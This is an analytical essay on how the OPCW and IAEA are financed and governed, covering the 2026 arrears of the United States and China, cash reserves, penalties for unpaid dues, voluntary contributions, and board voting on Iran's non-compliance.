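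In November, Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 to trust funds for specified purposes such as the Syria missions and training, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada Elbalad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026). None of this money went to the general budget. Unpaid dues also give a government that inspectors have criticised an easy reply. Iran's foreign minister accused Washington of "crippling the world's chemical weapons watchdog", as Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026) reported. His own government had left the IAEA's questions about undeclared nuclear sites open in 2025.

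### Why the two largest payers were late

Both governments' explanations for paying late have mainly concerned the UN itself. In April 2026 the United States told the UN that it would not release the billions it owed unless the UN cut costs and countered Chinese influence, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026). China's mission replied that the "root cause" of the UN's difficulties was its largest contributor's unpaid dues.

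China was also behind, owing the UN's regular budget about $430 million in July. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that China usually pays in instalments (Bloomberg, *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments*, 2026). He was certain that China would pay in full, according to *ООН может столкнуться с нехваткой ликвидности уже в сентябре* from Kazinform, Kazakhstan's state news agency.

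He could not be as sure of the United States, which had paid the UN nothing in 2025. It paid $160 million in February 2026, and in August the State Department told Congress it planned to pay $725 million towards the regular budget and $125 million towards peacekeeping. By the UN's count the country owed about $5 billion, although the US government says it owes much less. Amiri and Lee (2026), in *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*, reported that some Republicans in Congress objected because the plan did too little to address their complaints about the UN. Even an administration that has decided to pay may therefore have to argue with its own legislature first.

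These reasons don't fit the verification bodies very well. The OPCW is independent of the UN, and the American complaints about UN staffing and ideology have little bearing on whether inspectors should visit chemical plants. The American embassy in The Hague did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the missing dues. The United States may have withheld them as part of a wider decision to hold back money from international organisations.

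Part of the American delay is much older than this dispute. Since the 1980s the United States has usually paid its dues to international bodies late in the calendar year, using money from its budget year that begins on 1 October. A body can just about manage if only the United States pays late, because the other members' 75 percent, if paid on 1 January, lasts nine months, until the American payment becomes possible. If China, which owes another 19 percent of the IAEA's dues, also pays late, the money runs out in the second half of July.

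### How long a reserve lasts

International organisations cover such gaps from a working capital fund. Members pay into the fund once, and the secretariat draws on it while waiting for dues, then uses the dues to refill it. This works well when dues are late, but if they are never paid, the fund is not refilled.

Suppose that a reserve equals *m* months of normal spending and that a member with a share *s* of the dues stops paying. How long the cash lasts depends on when the others pay. If they all pay on 1 January:

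months until the cash runs out = 12(1 − *s*) + *m*

If they pay in equal monthly instalments, the reserve has to fill the gap from the start:

months until the cash runs out = *m* / *s*

The table applies both formulas to a payer with a 25 percent share. The OPCW figures use the €8 million reserve. The IAEA figures assume that its working capital fund is still about €15 million, the level members maintained for many years.

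| | OPCW | IAEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve, in months of spending | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Cash lasts, if the others pay on 1 January | 10.2 months | 9.4 months |
| Cash lasts, if the others pay monthly | 4.6 months | 1.7 months |
| Reserve needed to get through one year | €21 million | €111 million |
| Reserve needed to get through two years | €41 million | €221 million |

The first formula comes close to what happened at the OPCW. With a quarter of the dues missing, it predicts that cash would run out in early November. Dallafior reported the reserve spent on 23 November and paused operations a week later. For the IAEA, the formula predicts that the money would have lasted until early August if the United States and China had paid nothing and every other member had paid in full. That is close to Grossi's estimate of mid-August, but the match is partly luck, because many smaller members had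 not paid by June either.

The UN began 2026 with no liquidity reserves, according to Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). The United Nations (2026) reported that members' payments early in the year slightly exceeded its forecast, but that its cash in hand would cover its legal obligations only through mid-August. With no reserve to draw on, it had to keep restricting its spending.

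Raising the OPCW's reserve from €8 million to €21 million over five years would add about 3 percent to each year's budget. The sum is affordable, but it would have to come from the same members that hold budgets down, and the United States would owe more than a fifth of it. A new body could avoid this dispute by collecting the reserve when states join, before they have any grievances.

A reasonable objection to large reserves is that they could encourage a main contributor to default. If a body can survive a year without that contributor's dues, the other members may stop pressing for payment, and the contributor can default without feeling responsible for cancelled inspections. This worry applies best to a government that only wants to save money. A government that withholds dues to force reforms needs the threat of a shutdown, which a reserve weakens. In 2026 the United States withheld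 UN dues mainly to force reforms, so a larger reserve would probably have reduced Washington's leverage more than it encouraged Washington to withhold.

### Refunds of money that never arrived

For 80 years, a UN rule made late payment more damaging. The UN credited any unspent part of its budget to its members, as a deduction from their future dues. This is sensible when an organisation collects 100, spends 90 and gives 10 back. But the rule also applied when the UN had a budget of 100 and spent only 75 because it had collected only 75. It then had to credit its members, including the one that had not paid, with 25 that it had never received.

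The effect compounds. An example is an organisation with a budget of 100 a year and a member with a 25 percent share that never pays. The organisation spends whatever it collects and credits the unspent part of the budget to the next year's bills.

| | Old rule: dues billed | Old rule: cash received | New rule: dues billed | New rule: cash received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 75 |
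| Year 2 | 75 | 56 | 100 | 75 |
| Year 3 | 56 | 42 | 100 | 75 |

If a member owing a quarter of the dues stopped paying, the organisation's income would fall by more than half in three years. In practice the fall was slower, because debtors paid some of what they owed and credits took time to appear on the bills. By 2026 the fall was serious enough that the president of the General Assembly called the rule "Kafkaesque".

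On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN now returns unspent money only when it has the cash to do so (Global Issues, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Ramanathan said that refunds in December would go only to members that had paid in full, which gives prompt payers a small reward. The reform stops a shortfall in one year from spreading to the next, but it brings in no new money, so the organisation still has only 75 to spend (right-hand side of the table).

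The OPCW has a milder version of the same problem. It pays for part of its 2026 budget with some of the money left over from late dues. This is real cash, but the OPCW uses it to lower a later year's bills instead of keeping it in reserve. The sum is at most €2.7 million, enough for about twelve days of normal spending, but saving a similar sum every year would have built a useful reserve by 2026 without asking members for anything extra.

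### Penalties for debtors

The IAEA's main penalty for arrears, set out in Article XIX of its Statute, is loss of the vote. It applies when a member's arrears reach the amount due for the previous two years, unless the General Conference decides that the member could not help defaulting. The OPCW has a similar rule. Carlson and Tilemann judge that the threat has so far been enough to prevent long defaults at the IAEA.

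Because the rule counts money owed, a partial payment postpones the penalty. If a member pays a fraction *p* of its dues each year, its arrears grow by (1 − *p*) of a year's dues, so:

years until it loses its vote = 2 / (1 − *p*), rounded up

A member that pays nothing keeps its vote for two years. One that pays 20 percent of its dues each year, the share the United States had paid the OPCW by October, keeps it for three, and one that pays half keeps it for four. A member that always pays exactly one year late never loses its vote. If a member that owes a quarter of the body's dues pays nothing for two years, the body loses half a year's budget. The table on reserves includes a two-year figure because a smaller fund could run out before the penalty begins.

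Whether the penalty works depends on how much the debtor values its vote. In 1999 the United States was close to losing its vote in the UN General Assembly and paid enough to keep it. The CTBTO can suspend a vote after one year. The United States lost its vote there in the 2000s, and few in the administration seemed to mind. A seat on the IAEA's board, where members discuss Iran and vote on budgets, is probably worth more to Washington than either vote. A shorter deadline at the IAEA might therefore get the United States to pay, but a one-year deadline would also penalize poorer members that have trouble finding the money.

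The International Labour Organization has tried a different penalty, refusing posts to nationals of countries that owe it money. Governments care about senior posts, and this penalty can take effect as soon as a vacancy opens. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Director General must already consider members' contributions when recruiting, after competence and integrity, so the agency might be able to adopt a similar policy without an amendment. Americans headed the IAEA's management department from the 1990s into the 2020s, and the United States would not want to lose that position.

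In an inspectorate, however, the policy would also hurt the employer. Few countries have people who have worked with weapons-grade plutonium or destroyed nerve gas, and the United States has many of them. Refusing to hire American inspectors for several years could deprive the IAEA or the OPCW of expertise that is hard to find elsewhere. Limiting the ban to senior management would avoid most of that damage and still affect the posts governments care about most.

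Withholding services has the opposite weakness, since it works best on the members that contribute least to the budget. Mayhew and Kirsten explain that the IAEA considers whether a country has paid its share of the Technical Cooperation Fund when it allocates projects and equipment. This gives a government waiting for a radiotherapy machine good reason to pay, but the United States receives no such projects, so withholding them would not affect it.

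Interest would be more suitable for members that pay in full but late. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies, charges interest on overdue contributions. At 3 percent a year, China would owe about €1.9 million if it paid its 2026 dues to the IAEA nine months late. That would partly compensate the agency for the delay and give Chinese officials a reason to pay in January. Interest would have no effect on a government that had decided not to pay its dues.

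All these penalties also have an upper limit, because a debtor can leave, as the United States has done with the World Health Organization and UNESCO under the Trump administration. If it left the IAEA, the other members would have to raise their dues by a third to keep the same budget, and China's bill for 2026 would rise from €84.5 million to about €113 million. Grossi said in August that the UN could not work effectively without American contributions, and that he did not see any of the other large contributors offering to pay instead.

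## Deciding what voluntary money may pay for

When members hold dues down or pay them late, a verification body can ask governments for voluntary contributions. The IAEA requires dues to pay for inspections but lets donors pay for research, training and equipment. This rule has mostly kept donors from paying inspectors. After decades of tight budgets, though, the IAEA also seeks donations to help run the cameras and analyse the samples that inspectors rely on. It would be safer to use dues for everything needed to reach this year's findings, and donations for work that improves later inspections.

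### Where the IAEA draws the line

The IAEA pays for field inspections and inspectors' salaries only from its regular budget, according to IAEA officials and documents cited in GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024). The IAEA says core work cannot depend on donations because they are not guaranteed. The rule also helps inspectors appear impartial, because a government under suspicion cannot claim that a rival hired them.

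Findlay (2025) notes in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* that the IAEA leaves safeguards posts empty when money is short, and that it may not use donations or donated staff to fill them. The number of inspectors therefore depends on what members agree to pay in dues. Practice is looser at headquarters, where the section that designs inspection methods has trouble filling its regular posts for lack of money and relies on experts whom governments lend for free.

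### The support programmes

Most donated help for safeguards comes through member state support programmes. The United States set up the first in 1977, when members wanted the IAEA to apply safeguards and leave research to governments. By the end of 2023, 23 countries and the European Commission had such programmes.

The IAEA publishes a list of the capabilities it lacks. Every two years it turns the list into a plan of projects, then sends specific requests, called tasks, to governments it thinks will be interested. Each government decides which tasks to accept. In 2022 the IAEA was tracking 410 tasks. The United States had accepted 105, the European Commission 35, France 29 and China three.

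Donors can meet a request in several ways:

- **Cash.** Donors usually earmark it, meaning that they tie it to a particular activity.
- **Goods and services.** Two Australian laboratories analyse samples, for example, and Germany trains inspectors to work at enrichment plants.
- **People.** In 2022 donors paid for 35 "cost-free experts", specialists who stay for one to seven years, and 24 junior officers. They worked on training and data analysis, among other things, but not as inspectors.

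The programmes can produce equipment that the IAEA could not afford to develop, though not always quickly. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a device to check uranium cylinders at enrichment plants without an inspector present. Two American laboratories worked out the method with US government money. After seeing their results, the IAEA formally requested a prototype in 2013 and received it in February 2022.

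Donated money comes from fewer countries than dues do. In 2022, IAEA safeguards received $160.6 million from the regular budget and $27.4 million in voluntary cash. The United States pledged $17.6 million in cash for safeguards that year, equal to nearly two thirds of the voluntary total. Across all IAEA programmes, the United States provided about 76 percent of the voluntary cash and about 25 percent of the dues.

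### Work listed as "unfunded"

The IAEA's budgets list some work as "unfunded", which leaves it to donors. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, this work came to €87.6 million in 2018, equal to 24 percent of the operational regular budget. By 2023 it had reached €149.5 million, or 36 percent. Findlay's figures for 2024 add up to €188.9 million, or 44 percent.

These sums are what the IAEA would like to spend, which may be more than it needs, but Findlay considered some of the work on the 2025 list essential. The safeguards items total €34.8 million, not counting Iran, North Korea and inspections in the nuclear-armed states. They include €10.3 million to supply and service instruments, €7.0 million for computer systems, €3.2 million for training and €2.5 million for analysing samples. Developing new instruments, the kind of work the support programmes began with, accounts for only €0.5 million.

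So dues pay for inspectors to visit a plant, but not for all the upkeep of the cameras that monitor it between visits. Donors usually cover the rest. In 1998 GAO warned that if budgets stayed frozen while safeguards expanded, the IAEA would probably turn to the United States for large voluntary contributions.

### The Nuclear Security Fund

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the IAEA expanded its work on nuclear security, which means helping governments protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage. In March 2002 the Director General set up the Nuclear Security Fund to pay for it. Mayhew and Kirsten list four models that the IAEA considered:

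1. voluntary contributions with suggested amounts, called indicative targets
2. voluntary contributions without targets
3. compulsory contributions to a special fund
4. compulsory contributions through the regular budget

The IAEA chose voluntary contributions without targets. Some people argued even then that nuclear security would eventually need predictable, compulsory funding, but members have never reached consensus on this. A likely reason is that states that do not support the IAEA's role in nuclear security resist large increases in its regular budget for that work, according to the American news site HSToday's summary of a later GAO review. A voluntary fund allowed supporters to start without persuading the opponents. Targets would probably have met similar resistance, since even a suggested share implies that every member ought to pay.

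The IAEA's board approves a three-year plan for nuclear security, but donors largely decide which parts go ahead because they often direct their gifts to specific projects. According to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Studies IAEA Nuclear Security Funds*, the State Department acknowledged that such funding is "voluntary, unpredictable, and often comes with conditions". But it rejected GAO's advice to assess whether the IAEA could meet its long-term needs this way. GAO later found that dependence on gifts was affecting the programme's planning, staffing and sustainability, and that the IAEA had not analysed ways to make the funding more stable.

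The lack of targets also makes a shortfall harder to see. Anyone can work out how far a member has fallen short of its share of the Technical Cooperation Fund's yearly target, but a government that halves its gift to the Nuclear Security Fund has no target to miss. A hidden shortfall is less serious for nuclear security than it would be for inspections, because each state is responsible for guarding its own material and the IAEA's security work does not involve deciding whether a state has broken a treaty.

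### Paying to monitor the Iran deal

In January 2014, Iran began limiting its nuclear work under an interim agreement that gave it some relief from sanctions. The IAEA had to increase its monitoring immediately. It asked members for about €5.5 million in voluntary contributions to cover six months of extra inspector activity, and the United States offered $1 million, as Ynetnews reported. When the negotiators later extended the agreement, the IAEA needed another €4.6 million in voluntary contributions, according to the International Business Times. In August 2015, the Director General warned that the money for monitoring Iran would run out by the end of September, The Washington Times (2015) reported.

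The IAEA estimated that monitoring the final deal, reached in July 2015, would cost an extra €9.2 million a year, about 7 percent of its verification budget for 2016. Members donated the full amount for that year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The donors to Iran monitoring included the United States and Canada, which had closed its embassy in Tehran in 2012. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal* suggested that the extra staff and equipment could cost two or three times the IAEA's estimate.

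From 2017, the IAEA planned to take €5.2 million a year from its regular budget, which members' dues fund, and raise the remaining €4.0 million from donors. GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) explains that the dues would pay for inspectors and for work under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. The IAEA applies this protocol in many countries, so it was reasonable for all members to pay for it.

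Several things probably kept the rest out of the regular budget. Members had negotiated the 2016 budget before the deal was signed. Because the budget was held to zero real growth, they would have had to cut other work or make an exception for Iran. Many of the deal's special limits were also temporary, and only Iran, six other governments and the European Union had negotiated them. Other members could reasonably object to paying for terms they had not agreed to.

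The IAEA's rule is less absolute than its officials described it to GAO. Until the end of 2016, donors paid for the extra inspectors' work in Iran. The Congressional Research Service also mentions voluntary contributions for additional inspections in North Korea. In practice, the rule has applied to routine inspections, and the IAEA has relaxed it when a sudden agreement required more inspectors than dues could pay for.

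The United States left the deal in 2018, but the monitoring continued. By 2025 the regular budget covered most of its cost, according to Findlay. Some of the work still depended on donations. In November 2023 the IAEA needed €2.2 million from donors for the coming year. The United States offered €1 million and asked others to supply the rest, according to Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement* (2023).

### What donations do well and badly

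Speed is the best argument for voluntary money. Without it, the IAEA would have had to wait for the next regular budget or take money from inspections elsewhere to expand its work in Iran in early 2014. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States pledged $2 million for safeguards there within the year. Donations also let governments pay for more verification without first winning a two-thirds vote on the budget.

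Income from donations is erratic. The IAEA's voluntary income rose 16 percent in 2023, from €242.4 million to €280.3 million. In 2024 it fell 11 percent while income from dues rose 2 percent, according to the IAEA's accounts. Spending on salaries and benefits grew 14.6 percent that year, partly because the IAEA had added posts funded by donors. Money left from earlier gifts can pay the people in these posts for a while, but a second drop in donations could force the IAEA to let some of them go.

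Gifts can also create costs for the regular budget. Suppose a donor gives the IAEA €1 million worth of cameras that cost €150,000 a year to service. Over ten years, the IAEA would have to spend €1.5 million on servicing them.

Donors' priorities also affect what gets funded, even when the IAEA writes the requests. The agency considers each government's interests before deciding whom to ask, so a need that interests no donor may go unmet for years. If donors keep covering shortfalls, other members see inspections continue and have less reason to raise the regular budget.

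### Whether donors changed what inspectors verify

There is little evidence that donors have changed which countries inspectors visit or what inspectors conclude. From 1980 to 2022, total days of inspection did not measurably rise with voluntary spending, after accounting for other influences such as new safeguards agreements. This suggests that gifts did not regularly buy more inspections, but a comparison of totals could not reveal a shift of effort from one country to another.

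Iran is the clearest case of such a shift. GAO reported in 2016 that the IAEA planned to move 18 experienced inspectors there from other divisions. The agency considered using remote monitoring and experts provided free of charge to make up for possible staff shortages elsewhere. Donations helped make the shift possible, but the donors did not impose it, since the UN Security Council had requested the monitoring in Iran and the IAEA's board had authorised it.

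Donors have more say over inspections in the nuclear-armed states, which the NPT does not require. The IAEA's 2025 budget provided no regular funding for them. In 2022 the United States pledged $750,000 to cover the IAEA's expenses at US Energy Department sites. If the United States stopped paying, the IAEA would probably have to cut back inspections there. The loss to verification would be small, because these states are known to have nuclear weapons and inspections cannot verify that they have none.

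A different concern with donated laboratory work is that a government whose samples tested positive might accuse the laboratory of bias. The US Air Force, for example, runs one of the American laboratories that analyse IAEA samples. To reduce this risk, the IAEA codes samples so that laboratories do not know where they came from, and uses laboratories in several countries.

Some influence could still go unnoticed. The IAEA does not record the value of donated goods and services, so GAO could not calculate how much each government had given. Even a record of gifts would not show whether officials had avoided a request because they expected a major donor to dislike it.

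### A rule for sorting activities

A verification body can decide which activities donors may fund by asking what would happen if all donations stopped on 1 January. Members' dues should pay for any activity whose loss would prevent inspectors from finishing the year's checks or defending their findings. Donors may pay for other work, as long as the body chooses the tasks and sets aside money for any upkeep.

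| Activity | Who should pay | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors' salaries and travel | Dues | Inspections would stop without them |
| Servicing cameras and analysing samples | Dues | Findings depend on them |
| Developing a new instrument | Donors, then dues for its upkeep | Inspectors can use existing methods meanwhile |
| Training national officials to keep nuclear accounts | Donors | Inspectors can still check the accounts |
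| Helping states guard material against theft | Donors | It is not verification |
| A sudden new monitoring mission | Donors until the next budget, then dues | Dues cannot be raised in time |

New missions are the hardest to classify, because temporary voluntary funding can easily become permanent. When members approve a mission, they should also set the date on which dues will start paying for it. For the Iran deal, members would have agreed in 2015 to put all the monitoring into the 2017 budget, including the €4.0 million that the IAEA left to donors.

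The largest change for the IAEA would be to pay for instruments, sample analysis and basic computer infrastructure entirely from dues. On the 2025 figures, this would cost about €14 million a year, or 3 percent of the regular budget. The American share would be about €3.5 million, much less than the United States pledged to safeguards in cash in 2022, so the United States could reduce its gifts and pay less overall. Most of the cost would move to members that now give little or nothing. The United States might still object, because it can withdraw or redirect a gift but would owe dues every year.

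## Dividing seats and votes between payers and the inspected

Paying more gets a state few extra votes in a verification body. The United States pays a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget but has one vote of 35 on the board and one of 180 in the General Conference. Large payers have other sources of influence, such as permanent seats and offers of aid, and they usually get their way when other members agree with them or don't care enough to resist. Poorer states have enough votes to block a budget, so the payers have to offer them something in return for inspections. The IAEA board can rule against a state without the consent of any great power, but only the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto, can impose penalties.

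### Who decides what at the IAEA

The IAEA's Statute divides power among the General Conference, the Board of Governors and the Director General. The conference elects most of the board, and the board judges whether states have kept their safeguards agreements. The Director General runs the inspectorate under the board's authority.

| Decision | Who takes it | Majority needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
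| Size of the budget | Board, then conference | Two thirds of those voting, in both |
| Finding that a state is in non-compliance | Board | More than half of those voting |
| Report to the Security Council | Board | More than half of those voting |
| Suspension of a member for persistent violations | Conference, if the board recommends it | Two thirds of those voting |
| Appointment of the Director General | Board, with the conference's approval | Two thirds of the board |

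If all 35 board members vote, finding a state in breach of its obligations takes 18 votes, while raising the budget by any amount takes 24. Abstentions don't count as votes, so a finding can pass with fewer than 18.

Board seats depend on technology and geography. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including uranium production. If any of eight world regions has no member among those ten, the board adds that region's most advanced member. Mostly the same countries hold the designated seats, currently 13, each year. The conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot stand again immediately. Fifteen of the elected seats go to Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and seven to Europe.

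Neither kind of seat depends on what a country pays. India pays about 1 percent of the budget and South Africa about a quarter of 1 percent, yet both normally have designated seats. Spain pays more than the two combined but has to stand for election.

The division of seats is also hard to change. In 1999 the conference approved expanding the board to 43 seats, but far too few members have accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

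### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. If the board agrees, it tells the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for the board's report. In practice, the Director General describes what inspectors have found and leaves the board to decide whether to call it non-compliance.

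In November 2003 Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it was processed and stored. The United States wanted to take the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred to negotiate, and Iran suspended its enrichment work during the talks. The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment, and the three European governments then sided with the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*.

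The board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. The resolution, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), based this finding on the November 2003 report. The board had therefore known the main facts for 22 months, and diplomacy caused the delay.

It still did not report Iran to the Security Council. An early draft would have done so at once, but too many members objected. Russia and China agreed to a report in January 2006, when the Western governments agreed that the council would wait until after the board's March meeting before acting. The board voted to report Iran on 4 February, as Kerr describes in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused.

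The second case took longer. In 2025 Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. He could not tell whether Iran had used up the material, mixed it with declared stocks or kept it outside safeguards. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance but again put off reporting it to the Security Council, according to the resolution in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

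The board put off the report three more times before making it on 9 September 2026, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). That was almost 15 months after the finding, compared with just over four months in the earlier case.

The table shows these four votes and the board's 2011 vote to report Syria over a reactor that Israel had destroyed. The last column applies a stricter rule, requiring at least two thirds of all 35 members to vote in favour.

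| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote | Would pass if 24 votes were needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran, finding, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Iran, report, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Syria, finding and report, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | No |
| Iran, finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 | No |
| Iran, report, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 | No |

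The Statute's lower threshold therefore determined the outcome of most of these votes. It lets a board act when many members would rather not take sides, but it also produces findings that a large minority has not endorsed. The Security Council took strong action only after the February 2006 vote, the one that would have passed under either rule. Russia's and China's support probably mattered more than the size of the majority.

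Unpaid dues also kept one member from voting in September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Its vote would not have changed the result, but excluding a few members this way could decide a close vote.

The board's caution was partly practical, because a state may respond to a vote against it by restricting inspectors' access. After the vote of February 2006, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and had the IAEA remove cameras that its basic agreement did not require. After the finding in June 2025, it announced a new enrichment plant. That November the board passed another resolution on Iran, and Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But a board that never acts gives states little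 reason to cooperate. Iran had left questions about its undeclared sites open for six years before the 2025 finding.

### The veto and the Baruch Plan

The Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to act, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a decision. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the council in September 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers council action unlikely. The council also took no action after the IAEA reported Syria to it in 2011.

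The United States tried to remove this obstacle before any other country had nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and license and inspect the rest. Any state that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to prevent this. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

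The Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps and to the voting rules. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. It proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and that the veto stay. In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without a veto, the Soviet government would have been subject to a majority that it expected to be permanently hostile. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949, so it might have rejected any plan that would have stopped that work.

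Some Americans thought that Baruch had made a mistake by insisting on removing the veto. Dean Acheson, whose committee had drafted the proposal on which the plan was based, doubted that voting rules would matter if a great power broke the treaty, since the other countries would still have to choose between war and accepting the violation. This argument is persuasive for violations by great powers, but less so for Iran or Syria, which the Security Council could have punished without risking a world war if their supporters had not had vetoes.

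The 2015 Iran deal partly solved the problem of Security Council vetoes by making the return of sanctions the default. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could restore the sanctions but not block them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. The method requires the great powers to agree in advance, as they did here for one country and for ten years, and it cannot make them enforce the sanctions.

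### Seats for industry and votes for money

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives industry more weight in a different way. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 members, elected for two years. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western states ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five, while the last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Sixteen of the seats normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries in their regions. These countries also receive many of the inspections, so the rule gives the states that bear the practical burden a say on the Council.

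The industrial seats on the OPCW's Executive Council are less secure than designated seats at the IAEA, because all member states vote on them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the council.

The council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for any decision of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In July 2020 it condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons with 29 votes, one more than it needed. But any member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. No state has ever demanded one, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and could invite another in return.

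The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, ties votes to money. Each member has a quota, the sum that it must make available to the fund. All members receive the same small number of basic votes, plus votes in proportion to their quotas:

member's votes = basic votes + quota / 100,000

The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the IMF. The most important decisions, including changes to quotas, need 85 percent, so the United States alone can block them.

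Tying votes to money changes how governments feel about paying. At the IAEA, a larger share of the budget is a burden that brings no extra votes, while at the IMF, emerging economies have campaigned for years to contribute more. But it also makes the shares hard to change. In 2010 IMF members agreed to move about 6 percent of quotas to faster-growing economies, and the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress was slow to approve it. China still has about 6 percent of IMF votes, although it produces around a sixth of the world's income. Its share of IAEA dues rose from 2 to 19 percent between 2010 and 2026 without a similar fight, probably because the increase didn't change anyone's votes.

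If IAEA board members voted in proportion to their dues, the September 2026 resolution would still have passed by a simple majority, because the four governments that proposed it together pay 38 percent of the budget and the three that opposed it pay about 21 percent. Under the IMF's 85 percent rule, however, China could have blocked it alone. Weighted voting with a high threshold would give the two largest payers a veto over findings about themselves and their friends. Small states would also find it hard to accept, since they would be admitting inspectors who answered mainly to a few rich governments.

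### What inspected states get in return

Developing countries joined the IAEA largely for help with nuclear technology, and many see inspections as a condition of getting it. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this view, since it promises cooperation on peaceful uses. Rich countries tend to see the aid as a way to get members to accept safeguards. Getmansky's statistical study of the IAEA's aid, *Who Gets What from IOs?*, found that about 80 percent of members receive some each year. Between 2004 and 2012 the average was about $400,000 per country, mostly for things like cancer treatment, pest control and water management.

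This bargain has produced an informal rule that money for safeguards and money for technical cooperation should grow together. The rule has lasted because twelve board members can block a larger safeguards budget, and Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific hold 15 of the elected seats. When members agreed to a rare real budget increase in 2003, mainly for safeguards, they raised the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund in the same package.

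The rule makes inspections more expensive for the payers. If both budgets must grow at the same rate, then on the 2026 figures, in millions of euros:

extra technical cooperation for each extra euro of verification = 129.1 / 171.4 = €0.75

If the United States also pledged its full share of the fund, it would pay about 44 cents for each extra euro of inspection instead of 25. At that price, some increases would no longer be worth it to Washington. But without the aid, the increase might not pass at all.

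Findlay calls the link between the safeguards and technical cooperation budgets "stultifying". It ties each programme's growth to the other's, regardless of need. A new enrichment plant creates work for inspectors, for example, but it does not increase the need for cancer treatment in Malawi. He proposed a wider bargain that would fund technical cooperation from the regular budget instead of voluntary pledges and charge most countries a fee for the services they received. Only the least developed countries would still get them almost free. Recipients would have more certainty and payers would have a limit on the cost, but middle-income countries, which have many of the votes, would lose free help.

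### Nuclear-armed states on the board

Critics of the IAEA object that states with nuclear weapons govern a system that mostly inspects others. In practice, the five states that the NPT exempts from inspection have designated seats on the agency's board. India, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, normally has one too. In 2005 it voted to find Iran in non-compliance, although Indian officials had long described the treaty as "nuclear apartheid".

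The complaint is only partly right about votes on the board. The five have 14 percent of the votes and pay more than half the dues. They also disagree among themselves, as the last two Iran votes showed. They could not have passed any of the resolutions without support from states that inspectors visit regularly. Japan, Germany and Canada, all heavily inspected, voted against Iran in both 2005 and 2006.

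The objection is stronger when applied to how the board treats different countries. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to near weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. South Korea was an American ally and had a seat on the board at the time. The quantities were far smaller than Iran's and South Korea cooperated with the investigation, so the difference in treatment was defensible. But because the Statute does not define non-compliance, nobody can show that the board would have treated an unfriendly country the same way.

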